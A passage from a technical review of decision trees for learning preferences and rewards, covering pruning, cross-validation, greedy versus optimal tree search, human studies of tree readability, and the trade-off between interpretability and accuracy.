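| 2 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25 | about 3 |
| 4 | 12.5 | fewer than 1 |

Uneven splits leave more choices in the larger branch, so real trees can grow deeper than this on one side. Still, a shortage of choices may partly explain why raising the limit above 6 made little difference in the depth experiment. The program had 220 choices in total, including 20 at the start, so few branches may have had enough left to grow past that depth.

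The thinning affects the thresholds more than the leaves' scores, which the program calculates from the separated pairs as well.

In reward trees learned from whole sequences, leaf size can also overstate the evidence. The 30 moments in the aircraft tree's low-altitude leaf came from only four flights. Moments from the same flight share a single estimated total, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

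### Why a smaller tree can predict better

A larger tree nearly always fits its training data better, but it can be less accurate on new data, even when the extra splits do no obvious harm. Suppose a tenant accepts 70% of flats regardless of their features. A tree with one leaf always predicts "accept" and is right 70% of the time. A tree with one flat in every leaf fits the training data perfectly. For a new flat, it predicts the answer the tenant gave for a similar training flat, which is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

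Leaves of intermediate size fall in between if each predicts the majority answer among its cases:

| Cases per leaf | Accuracy on new flats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 70% |

This is overfitting, and *DT-PBO*'s data on breast cancer screening show how large it can be. The researchers learned a separate tree for each respondent from 16 choices between screening programmes. On average, the trees got 97% of those choices right, but only 63% of the choices they hadn't seen. Each person had only two unseen choices, so one person's result means little, but the average covers more than 400 people.

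### Pruning

The usual remedy comes from CART. The program first grows a large tree and then removes the splits that don't earn their place. To decide which ones those are, it puts a price on size:

cost = errors + α × number of leaves

Here α is the penalty for each leaf. When α is 0, only errors count, so the large tree scores best. Raising α favors smaller trees.

Each group of splits has a value of α at which it stops being worth keeping. Suppose one part of a tree has four leaves, which together make 10 errors. If a single leaf replaced them, it would make 16. The cost of keeping the four leaves is 10 + 4α and the cost of replacing them is 16 + α. The two are equal when

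α = (errors after pruning − errors before) / (leaves removed) = (16 − 10) / (4 − 1) = 2

Once the penalty reaches 2 errors per leaf, the program can replace the four leaves with one. Another part of the same tree might have two leaves that make 4 errors, where a single leaf would make 5. Its value is (5 − 4) / (2 − 1) = 1, so the program prunes it first. The program prunes the part with the lowest value, called the weakest link, then recalculates the values and repeats until only one leaf is left. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, each contained in the one before.

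Stopping growth as soon as a split saves too few errors is simpler than pruning, but it can miss splits that are only useful together, as with the tenant who likes furnished flats on short leases and unfurnished flats on long ones. With 100 flats, a single leaf makes 50 errors, and splitting on furnishing alone still leaves 50. Adding the two splits on lease length brings the errors down to 0, but a program that requires an immediate improvement stops before making them. If the program does make the first split, perhaps because of a small imbalance in the data, pruning can evaluate all three splits together. They save 50 errors for three extra leaves, so pruning keeps them at any penalty below about 16.7 errors per leaf.

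Bewley and colleagues adapted pruning to preference data by counting wrongly predicted choices, as in their rule for splitting, with ties as mistakes. Their program prunes the tree back to a single leaf, at each step removing the split whose loss leaves the fewest mistakes. From the resulting series it picks the tree with the lowest value of

wrongly predicted choices + α × number of leaves

With this version, the program may select a smaller tree even when α is 0. Pruning an ordinary tree can't improve its fit to the training data, because two leaves that each predict their own majority never make more errors than one leaf that predicts their combined majority. In a reward tree, however, each leaf contributes to the total of every sequence that passes through it, so how much one split helps depends on which other splits are in the tree.

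For example, suppose a tree with one split predicts 12 choices wrongly. The best available second split, on altitude, reduces the mistakes to 8. Two more splits, on distance and then speed, reduce them to 7 and then 6. But the tree might make only 4 mistakes without the altitude split. That split was the best choice when the program made it, but the later splits have made it harmful. Pruning can remove it even without a penalty on size.

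Bewley and colleagues also justify pruning reward trees by citing Tien and colleagues, who found that causal confusion is more likely in reward models with greater capacity. A tree with fewer splits has fewer chances to reward something irrelevant. But pruning counts mistakes on recorded choices, so it won't remove an irrelevant split that happens to predict those choices well.

### Choosing the size

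A developer can't use training error to choose α or a depth limit, because larger trees fit the training data more closely. The standard solution is to hold back some of the data, fit trees of several sizes to the rest, and keep the size that does best on the held-back part. In five-fold cross-validation, the program divides the data into five parts and holds back each part in turn, so every case is tested once. It then averages the five results for each size and fits a final tree of the best size to all the data.

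Which control is used seems to matter much less than tuning it by cross-validation. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) tested five controls on 109 datasets, tuning each by cross-validation: the depth, the number of splits, a penalty per leaf, the minimum leaf size, and a smoothing value that pulls the estimates of small leaves towards an even split. The trees were optimal, meaning they had the fewest errors possible for their size. There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the five controls, but all of them were more accurate than leaving the size untuned. Tuning only the depth or the minimum leaf size produced slightly larger trees, because neither directly limits the number of leaves. A penalty per leaf or a limit on splits is therefore better for someone who wants a readable tree.

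With pairwise data, it is easy to make the mistake of holding back individual pairs, which biases this test towards trees that are too large. Suppose the tenant preferred flat A to B and B to C, and both choices are in the training data, while the choice between A and C is in the test data. The first two choices almost determine the third. A large tree can put each flat in its own leaf, score the three in the right order, and predict the test choice correctly without learning anything useful about rent or journey times.

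To test how well a tree will do on new flats, developers should hold back whole flats, along with every choice that involves them. Suppose the tenant has compared all pairs of 40 flats and the developers hold back eight. About 64% of the choices are between the other 32 flats and can be used for training. Another 4% are between two held-back flats and provide the cleanest test. The remaining third pair a held-back flat with one of the 32, and developers can use them as a second, easier test, but not for training.

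The same applies to people, because one person's choices reflect the same tastes and habits. A tree trained on half of someone's choices therefore has an advantage in predicting the other half. If the tree will serve new people, it should be tested on people whose choices were not used in training. If it will only serve one tenant choosing from a fixed list, holding back single pairs for testing is reasonable.

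*DT-PBO* ran a stricter test of this kind on its tree for ranking patients' messages, training it on one inbox and testing it on another. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 69.9%. The second inbox was probably harder, because a language model that wasn't trained on either inbox also did worse on it, with 65.0% against 70.3% on the first. That would explain about 5 of the 14 points. Much of the rest is probably overfitting to patterns in the first inbox that didn't carry over to the second.

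### Greedy trees and optimal trees

Pruning can only cut back a tree that the program has already grown, so a poor first split stays in every pruned version except the one with a single leaf.

The light-and-quiet example shows how greedy growth goes wrong. A program that always makes the split that corrects the most errors, limited to depth 3, starts by splitting x at 0.5. To reach 93.75% accuracy, it would next have to cut each half into two strips. But that step corrects no errors by itself, because the tenant still rejects most flats in both left-hand strips and accepts most flats in both right-hand ones. The program instead splits on y, which corrects errors immediately, and ends up with 90.6% accuracy.

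Greedy programs partly avoid this problem by measuring how mixed each group is instead of counting errors. Gini impurity, the usual measure for yes-or-no answers, falls when a split separates a group with 10% acceptances from one with 40%, even though the prediction for both is "reject". On the 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees were significantly more accurate when built with such measures than when built by counting errors. Optimal trees were more accurate when built by counting errors.

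This need not conflict with Bewley and colleagues' finding that greedy reward trees did better when they split on mistakes than when they split on variance. They measured the variance of estimated scores, which are only loosely related to the choices, while Gini impurity is calculated from the choices themselves.

An optimal tree has the lowest loss of any tree within a given size limit. In 2017 Bertsimas and Dunn expressed the search for one as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They reported that the resulting trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new data.

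GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020, finds the tree that minimises

share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of leaves

GOSDT makes the same trade-off as pruning, but considers every possible tree up to a given depth, not just cut-down versions of one greedy tree. With 1,000 cases and a penalty λ of 0.005 per leaf, each additional leaf has to correct at least five errors to offset its penalty.

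GOSDT doesn't have to build every tree. For each possible first split, it tracks the lowest objective value that a tree starting with that split could still reach, and the lowest it has found so far. If the lowest value one split could reach is higher than the value already found for another, GOSDT discards every tree that starts with the worse split. It also stores and reuses the solutions to smaller problems, since different sequences of splits often lead to the same group of cases.

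Other researchers found that optimal trees were less accurate than CART's. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how the methods were compared. Bertsimas and Dunn found their gain of 1 to 2 points when both methods had the same depth limit. Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021) let greedy trees grow to depth 30, but penalized each leaf in GOSDT's trees so heavily that they averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

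Van der Linden and colleagues tuned both CART and optimal trees and compared them at equal depth. Optimal trees were more accurate on new data, by 1.3 points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times larger. The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore that they need fewer leaves to reach the same accuracy.

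More data doesn't remove the difference between greedy and optimal trees. One experiment used data generated from known trees of depth 3 with eight leaves. With 1,000 cases, CART reached about 98% accuracy at that depth, and further cases didn't help because it kept choosing the same greedy splits. Without a depth limit, it reached 100%, but it used 11 leaves where the optimal method used eight. On a real dataset about electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases, CART needed more than 100 leaves to match an optimal tree with eight.

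They also tested the long-standing concern that optimal trees overfit more because they search harder for a good fit. Untuned optimal trees did overfit small datasets, but tuned ones did better than greedy trees of the same depth, including on artificial data with many wrong labels.

### Faster searches

Most of these methods require yes-or-no features, so somebody first has to turn a number such as rent into tests such as "above £1,000?". A coarse set of tests may leave out the best threshold, while a test for every possible threshold makes the search far slower. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents ConTree, a method that works on the original numbers.

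ConTree saves time by ruling out ranges of thresholds. Suppose the best tree that starts with a split at £1,200 makes five more errors than the best tree found so far. Moving the threshold past one flat sends that flat to the other branch, which can correct at most one error. Moving it past five or fewer flats can therefore at best match the best tree found so far, so ConTree skips those thresholds.

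On 16 datasets, ConTree's trees were on average about 5% more accurate on new data than CART's at the same size limit, and 0.7% more accurate than optimal trees built on coarse yes-or-no features. The advantage over CART is much larger than the 1.3 to 1.7 points in the broader comparison, possibly because several of the 16 datasets have between four and twelve possible answers. For example, a tree with eight leaves that has to distinguish seven kinds of bean has only one leaf to spare. A pairwise choice has only two answers, like all the data in the broader comparison, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide for preference trees.

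Depth remains the main obstacle to finding optimal trees. ConTree found one in less than a second at depth 2 and in at most 136 seconds at depth 3, but at depth 4 it failed to finish within four hours on four of the 16 datasets. Much of that time may be spent proving that no better tree exists. In three of the four searches that Brita and colleagues examined over time, a good tree appeared early. A method that gives a usable tree whenever someone stops it would therefore help, and *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) aims to provide one.

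Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, save time by giving up the guarantee of finding an optimal tree. Their method, SPLIT, searches all combinations of splits near the top of the tree and assumes greedy splits below that. A poor split does less harm near a leaf than at the top, because it affects only a few cases and few splits follow it. They report that SPLIT is more than 100 times faster than the leading optimal methods, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

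Another team's results were less favourable to SPLIT. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) ran it on 26 datasets with a 15-minute training limit. Its average accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 85.2% for CART. SPLIT needs yes-or-no features, and converting these datasets to that form may have lowered its accuracy, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

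These measurements all come from data in which every case has a label. The same methods suit comparison trees, but the data for utility trees and reward trees lacks such labels. Bewley and colleagues list alternatives to greedy splits as future work.

### Richer splits

Another way to make a tree smaller is to let each split use more than one cutoff. If a tenant wants a journey of between 15 and 40 minutes, long enough to read but not too tiring, an ordinary tree needs two splits. Upadhya and Cohen's method, ShapeCART, needs only one. For each feature, it grows a small inner tree that divides the values into ranges, then sends each range left or right. It splits on the feature that separates the answers best. A reader sees each split as a coloured strip showing where each range goes.

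The table gives the average accuracy on new data across the 26 datasets. The last column is for trees whose splits can have three branches.

| Depth | CART | ShapeCART | ShapeCART, up to three branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 85.1% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

ShapeCART gains about 1 point at each depth, close to what optimal trees gained over CART in the comparison of 109 datasets. The three-way trees gain about 3 points, but they can also be larger at the same depth. At depth 3, a three-way tree can have 27 leaves, while an ordinary tree has at most eight. The two-way trees also have an advantage over ordinary trees of the same depth, because one of their splits may contain several thresholds. In a ShapeCART tree for data on eye movements, three of the splits would each have required at least three more splits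 in an ordinary tree.

Splits can also combine two features. A single split on a weighted sum, such as "is x + y above 1?", gets the light-and-quiet example exactly right. BiCART, an existing method, uses such splits. Upadhya and Cohen also allowed curved or broken boundaries between two features. On the 23 datasets where they could run both methods, this raised average accuracy at depth 3 from 87.6% to 89.1%. On two datasets, their depth-2 trees did about as well as BiCART's depth-6 trees.

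A reader has to study a two-dimensional map to understand such a split, but can understand "is the rent above £1,200?" in a moment. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that their splits can take more effort to understand than ordinary ones, and recommend testing them with human readers.

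## How large a tree can people read?

Researchers usually judge how readable a tree is by counting its leaves or measuring its depth. These measures are convenient because a program can compute them while building the tree. But size is only a proxy for whether someone can use the tree to find out what they want to know.

### What the reader has to do

Suppose a program learns this tree from the choices of a new tenant:

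- Is the rent above £1,500 a month?
  - Yes: score −2.0 (20 flats)
  - No: is the journey to work over 45 minutes?
    - Yes: is there a garden?
      - Yes: score 0.5 (4 flats)
      - No: score −1.0 (4 flats)
    - No: is the flat on a main road?
      - Yes: is the rent above £1,000?
        - Yes: score −0.5 (2 flats)
        - No: score 1.0 (2 flats)
      - No: score 2.0 (8 flats)

To predict the score of one flat, a reader follows a single path through the tree. A flat at £1,700 takes one test, however many leaves the rest of the tree has. A flat at £900 on a main road, half an hour from work, takes four. The average across the 40 flats is 2.1 tests. Every flat would take three tests in a tree of depth 3 with all eight leaves, so this tree is less work for the typical flat even though it is deeper. To predict a choice between two flats, the reader follows two paths.

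To describe the tenant's preferences as a whole, a reader has to understand all six leaves, including those that few flats reach, and how they rank against each other. Six leaves make 15 pairs to compare and 20 leaves make 190, but a reader who sorts the leaves by score only has to compare neighbouring pairs.

Finding a mistake is harder, because nothing in the tree marks it. This tree scores a £1,400 flat that is an hour from work and has no garden higher than a £1,550 flat next door to the office. The tenant might find that absurd, yet a split on rent at £1,500 looks sensible. To catch the problem, a reader has to think of a flat like the second one and work out its score.

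Comparing two trees takes even more work. One tree might reject flats above £1,500 and then those over 45 minutes away, while another applies the same tests in the opposite order. The trees look different but reject the same flats. To check whether two six-leaf trees always agree, a reader may have to consider up to 36 pairs of leaves, one from each tree.

### Experiments with trees

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed test of how a tree's size affects how well people understand it. The study's 11 trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions: 19 experts with doctorates in data mining, 26 computing students and 7 other IT specialists. Four of the tasks had right answers.

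| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say what would have to change for an animal to fall in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual feature of a few animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The second task took longer partly because people had to click once for every level of the path.

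For a single animal, the length of the path mattered most. The researchers lengthened it one step at a time while keeping the number of leaves and branches fixed. This made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question as harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, except on the easiest questions.

The results were different when participants rated whole trees. The average difficulty rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. More than 90% of participants found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten. When two trees both had nine leaves, a depth of 2 rather than 4 made almost no difference.

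The correlation of 0.97 comes from only 11 trees and describes people's opinions. Nobody had to explain a whole tree in their own words. The closest test was the search for unusual features, which required people to scan most of the tree. Experts got 89% of those questions right and students 64%, although all the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. Both groups were nearly always right when classifying single animals. A tree can therefore be easy to use for one case but hard to learn from, even for people with some training.

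Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important and most common cases near the top. Two trees with the same number of leaves can differ a lot in how far down these cases are. In the new tenant's tree, half the flats need only one test, but if the tree started with the garden, every flat would need more than one.

### Tables, text and other formats

A tree may not be the easiest way to present a set of rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats by asking business students with no experience of any of them to classify cases, check statements and judge whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver and colleagues report that the results favoured decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one row.

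In another experiment, however, participants rated trees as clearly easier to understand than tables, three-dimensional graphs or lists of weights. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness of Expert Systems for Decision Support* compared these four ways of showing the rules in DEX, a program for building decision-support systems. The best format probably depends on the rules, the readers and the layout, so neither result is conclusive for preference trees.

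People's ratings can also be a poor guide to how well they understand something. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online tried to predict what an artificial agent would do, using a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. On average, those with the tree got over one more question right than those with either text. Yet people rated one of the texts as significantly more useful than the tree. In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people generally took longer on questions they rated as harder, so ratings are somewhat informative when the format stays the same.

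Some people don't want to see a whole tree. *EUCA* (2021), a study of which explanations ordinary users want from AI systems, showed participants a tree with two features and two levels. One participant called trees the most logical explanation, but several thought even this small tree was unnecessary on the first screen. Some wanted the program to mark their own position in the tree, so that someone pricing a house could follow the branch for that house. A marked branch makes it easier to predict one case, but it doesn't help someone who has to review the whole policy.

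### When the features are hard to read

A short tree is of little use if the reader doesn't know what its tests mean. Piltaver and colleagues showed participants the same small tree with its real names and with meaningless ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred the real names by an average of 1.54, and they preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92. By this measure, replacing the names did almost as much harm as adding six leaves.

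Unfamiliar concepts slow readers down even when they come with definitions. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested this with decision sets (lists of separate if-then rules) rather than trees. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The lists varied in length and in how many combined concepts they used, such as a named group of symptoms. Each additional rule added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly, and each additional concept added about six seconds.

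People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules named it once and reused the name. The researchers had expected the opposite. Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

Inventing compound features can make a tree smaller but harder to read. Suppose a developer defines a flat as "convenient" if it is within 20 minutes of work or next to a station. One split on "convenient" could replace two ordinary splits, so the tree would have fewer leaves, but the reader would have to look up or guess the definition. How much such features slow people reading a tree has not yet been measured.

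One split in *DT-PBO*'s tree for ranking patients' messages tests for "actionability", which a language model scored. Clinicians know what chest pain is, but two of them could easily disagree about whether a message is highly actionable, and so interpret the same split differently.

Preparing the data can make a familiar feature obscure. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training and other programmes. To keep attributes such as gender from influencing the assignments, they first adjusted the other features so that they no longer depended on those attributes. A test such as "is adjusted income above 0.3?" is short, but a caseworker can't tell who passes it. The researchers therefore added a step that translates the finished tree back into the original features.

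### Spotting mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do may still not notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. The models were linear regressions, which add up weighted features, so the results apply to trees only indirectly.

Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model that had either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every group, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model. For each flat, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats in the first experiment had more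 bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the two unusual flats, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who couldn't.

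The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people so much that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that these flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model.

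By contrast, a person reviewing a reward tree checks the rules, possibly before anyone has used them, without an odd case to alert them to a mistake. Experts have found serious mistakes this way. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which researchers inspected a readable pneumonia model and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. But such successes don't show how many mistakes readers miss. As the first section explained, Bewley and Lecue found the faults in their tree for the simulated car only after the car had failed.

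The New York experiments suggest two simple precautions. A reviewer could rank a few options before looking at the tree, then compare that ranking with the tree's. The options should include unusual ones, like a £1,550 flat next door to the office.

People also have difficulty working out how a change to a case would affect the recommendation. Lage and colleagues asked participants whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien were different. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to predict the recommendation, and they made more errors. Reviewers need to ask such questions to find out whether a tree would treat two people differently because of one feature.

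### Do explanations help people choose?

Sometimes the reader is also the person whose preferences the program is learning. *DT-PBO* argues that explanations help such people refine their preferences, and cites a study in which users with explanations settled on a favourite sooner. That study, *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025), tested MOLONE, a method that explains the choice between two options. MOLONE uses two Gaussian processes instead of trees. One predicts each option's outcomes, and the other estimates how much the person values them. The method changes each option slightly to find which features and outcomes most influence the estimates. It then lists those that matter more for the first option as reasons to choose it, and those that matter less as reasons against.

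Five expert users each made 10 choices, and those who saw explanations reached good options faster. With so few people, one unusually quick or careful user could have produced much of the difference. The options came from a standard mathematical test function, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people work out what they want in a flat or a treatment. In simulations, choices based on the explanations led to better options than choices with artificial human errors. This shows that the explanations contained useful information, but not that people would use it well.

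MOLONE's explanations also depend partly on its current estimate of what the person values. If the program wrongly infers from a few early choices that a tenant cares about gardens, it will present a garden as a reason to choose a flat. The tenant may correct the mistake, or may go along with it and confirm the program's estimate. Either response could make the tenant settle sooner, so speed alone can't show whether the explanation helped. A better test would be to ask people some time later whether they were still happy with their choice.

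A preference tree could have the same effect, since it also shows people a provisional account of what they want. But it also shows which rule the program is using, so a tenant could object directly to the split on gardens. An experiment with trees would be needed to find out whether people do this.

### Where the limits come from

Papers often treat a certain size as the most that people can understand. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), for example, criticises deep trees partly because their explanations exceed a limit of five to nine, and cites a 2000 study by the psychologist Jacob Feldman. But as Lage and colleagues describe it, Feldman's study showed that concepts become harder to learn as their logical complexity increases, which is not a limit on the length of a path.

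The range of five to nine matches George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Miller also pointed out that one item can contain a lot of information. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Someone following a path through a tree on paper can forget each test after answering it, so working memory probably matters more when the reader has to remember the tree or compare distant branches.

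Some evidence supports limiting trees to depth 3. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, which is within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested, and on average participants rated none of the tested trees as difficult to understand. But some of those trees had a depth of 7, so the same evidence also supports deeper trees with few leaves. If the aim is to make the whole tree readable, a limit on leaves has better support than a limit on depth.

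A limit of 20 leaves is well above the 11 in that experiment's largest tree. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) started with a tree of 19 leaves fitted to health data, but its participants saw smaller trees, with five to nine nodes. These experiments don't show that people can read a tree with 20 leaves, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees. An expert with patience may well manage 20 leaves, especially if they only need to follow single paths.

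These studies also don't show that everyone can reliably read a tree with eight leaves. Piltaver and colleagues' participants all worked in or studied computing, and they were reading about familiar animals. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, gave them a tutorial and up to six practice questions, and excluded more than half, nearly all for wrong answers to the practice questions. Their longest list had only ten rules. Preference trees also end in scores, which a reader has to compare, whereas the animal trees ended in names.

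A tree can also be too small to be useful. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for a mushroom dataset. One tests only whether the mushroom has an odour. The other takes 6.1 tests on average, and the researchers argue that it explains more because it shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction. They didn't test this with readers, but the point is sound, because a tree with one split leaves most questions unanswered even though anyone can read it.

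Developers can choose a size by testing it on the people who will use the tree. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to recognise patients who needed further tests for cancer. The trees needed enough rules to convey useful knowledge without overloading the learner. Comprehension was correlated with characteristics of the tree, so the researchers trained a model to predict how well people would understand a given tree. When they used the model to choose trees for a second task, about Crohn's disease, people understood the rules better and classified cases more accurately.

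## How much accuracy does a readable tree lose in predicting choices?

Leo Breiman, who helped to invent CART, thought that single trees gave up a good deal of accuracy. In an essay, Breiman (2001) gave them an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave his own random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. A random forest program grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a slightly altered version of the data and often with only a random selection of features available at each split, then takes a majority vote of their predictions. The trees' individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but nobody can follow 100 trees at once.

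The table shows the share of new cases that each method got wrong on six of Breiman's ten datasets.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Ionosphere | 2 | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Glass | 6 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 26 | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman concluded that simple models are generally not the most accurate, and called this the Occam dilemma. A pairwise choice has only two possible answers, so the two-class datasets in the first three rows are the most comparable to preference data. The forest halved the single tree's errors on two of these datasets and made almost no difference on the third.

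Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability have to conflict. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data come as a table of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate.

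Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did. This is a good reason to fit a readable model at some stage, though not necessarily as the final model. A developer could use a tree to find errors in the data and then fit a forest to the corrected data.

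Replying to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds that Breiman judged all trees by CART, which doesn't search for the best tree of a given size. That explains only part of the gap, because optimal trees beat CART by 1 to 2 percentage points at equal depth (see the section on depth). This is enough to close the gap on the diabetes data but not on the other five datasets.

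The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that accuracy almost always falls as models shrink, particularly when they become extremely small. Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on a sheet of paper, whether it is a tree or a sum of curves. Both sides expect a preference tree with eight leaves to lose some accuracy, because it is at the small end of that range.

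### What inconsistent choices hide

No model can predict the toss of a coin, and people's choices are partly random. Suppose that someone who faces the same pair many times gives their usual answer with probability q. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right only a share q of the time. Now take a tree that predicts the usual answer except in a share s of pairs. Its accuracy is

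(1 − s)q + s(1 − q) = q − (2q − 1)s

The second term on the left accounts for cases where the tree misjudges the usual answer but is right by luck because the person departs from that answer. The table shows the effect for a tree that misjudges 10% of pairs.

| Person gives usual answer | Best possible accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Visible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
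| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The tree is equally wrong about the person in every row. Only the visible loss shrinks.

Asking people the same question again helps estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same chatbot answer again in 68% of comparisons. If every pair was equally difficult and people chose the answer they usually prefer with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.8 and the best possible accuracy is 80%. If instead they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, they were certain about 36% of pairs, and the best possible accuracy is 68%. The maximum must lie between these two figures, provided that the answers were independent and nobody's tastes changed between them. A model that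 scores 75% on such data might therefore be close to the maximum.

The hidden loss is probably smaller in practice than the table suggests. People waver most over options they like about equally, and a coarse tree is also most likely to get those pairs wrong. But how often the tree misjudges the usual answer is what matters if it will recommend flats or rank patients. Researchers can measure this better by asking each test question several times. With q = 0.8, the majority of five answers matches the usual one 94% of the time, and the visible loss in the example rises from 6 points to nearly 9.

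### The argument from many good models

Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman took this as a warning against trusting any one model's explanation of the data. Rudin and her colleagues used it to argue for simple models, because if many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them are probably simple.

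*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which a good simple model must exist. A model counts as good if its error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error in a complex class, such as very large trees. Suppose that all models within some distance δ of one good model are also good, and that every complex model has a simple one within δ of it. Then the simple model near that good model is also good. If the set of good models has room for several such regions that don't overlap, each contains a different simple model.

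Noise helps because it lets more models predict almost as well as the true rule. The tenant in the earlier example accepts a flat when its scores for light and quiet add up to more than 1. If the tenant always follows this rule, a tree needs 64 leaves to come within one percentage point of the rule's accuracy. If the tenant follows it only 60% of the time, the formula above gives losses one-fifth as large, and 16 leaves are enough.

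Noise also leads complex models to fit chance patterns, so developers who test on new data end up choosing from simpler classes of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found, using 19 datasets, that the share of possible trees nearly as good as the best of their depth was larger for shallow trees than for deep ones. This makes a good shallow tree easier to find, but it doesn't show that the best shallow tree is as accurate as the best deep one.

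Rudin says the argument holds only if the data are noisy enough and simple models can come close to the complex ones. There is too little noise in tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer hardly ever varies and neural networks are much more accurate. Small trees also fail to meet the second condition when preferences follow a thin diagonal ridge, which they cannot approximate.

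A simpler model may also be too large to read. A tree with 200 leaves is simpler than a forest, and a large set of good models might contain thousands of such trees but none that fits on a page. Even if a good small tree exists, the program may not find it, especially when it learns from pairwise choices, because the methods that search for optimal trees need labelled cases. The argument is a good reason to try a small tree, but only a test can show how much accuracy it loses.

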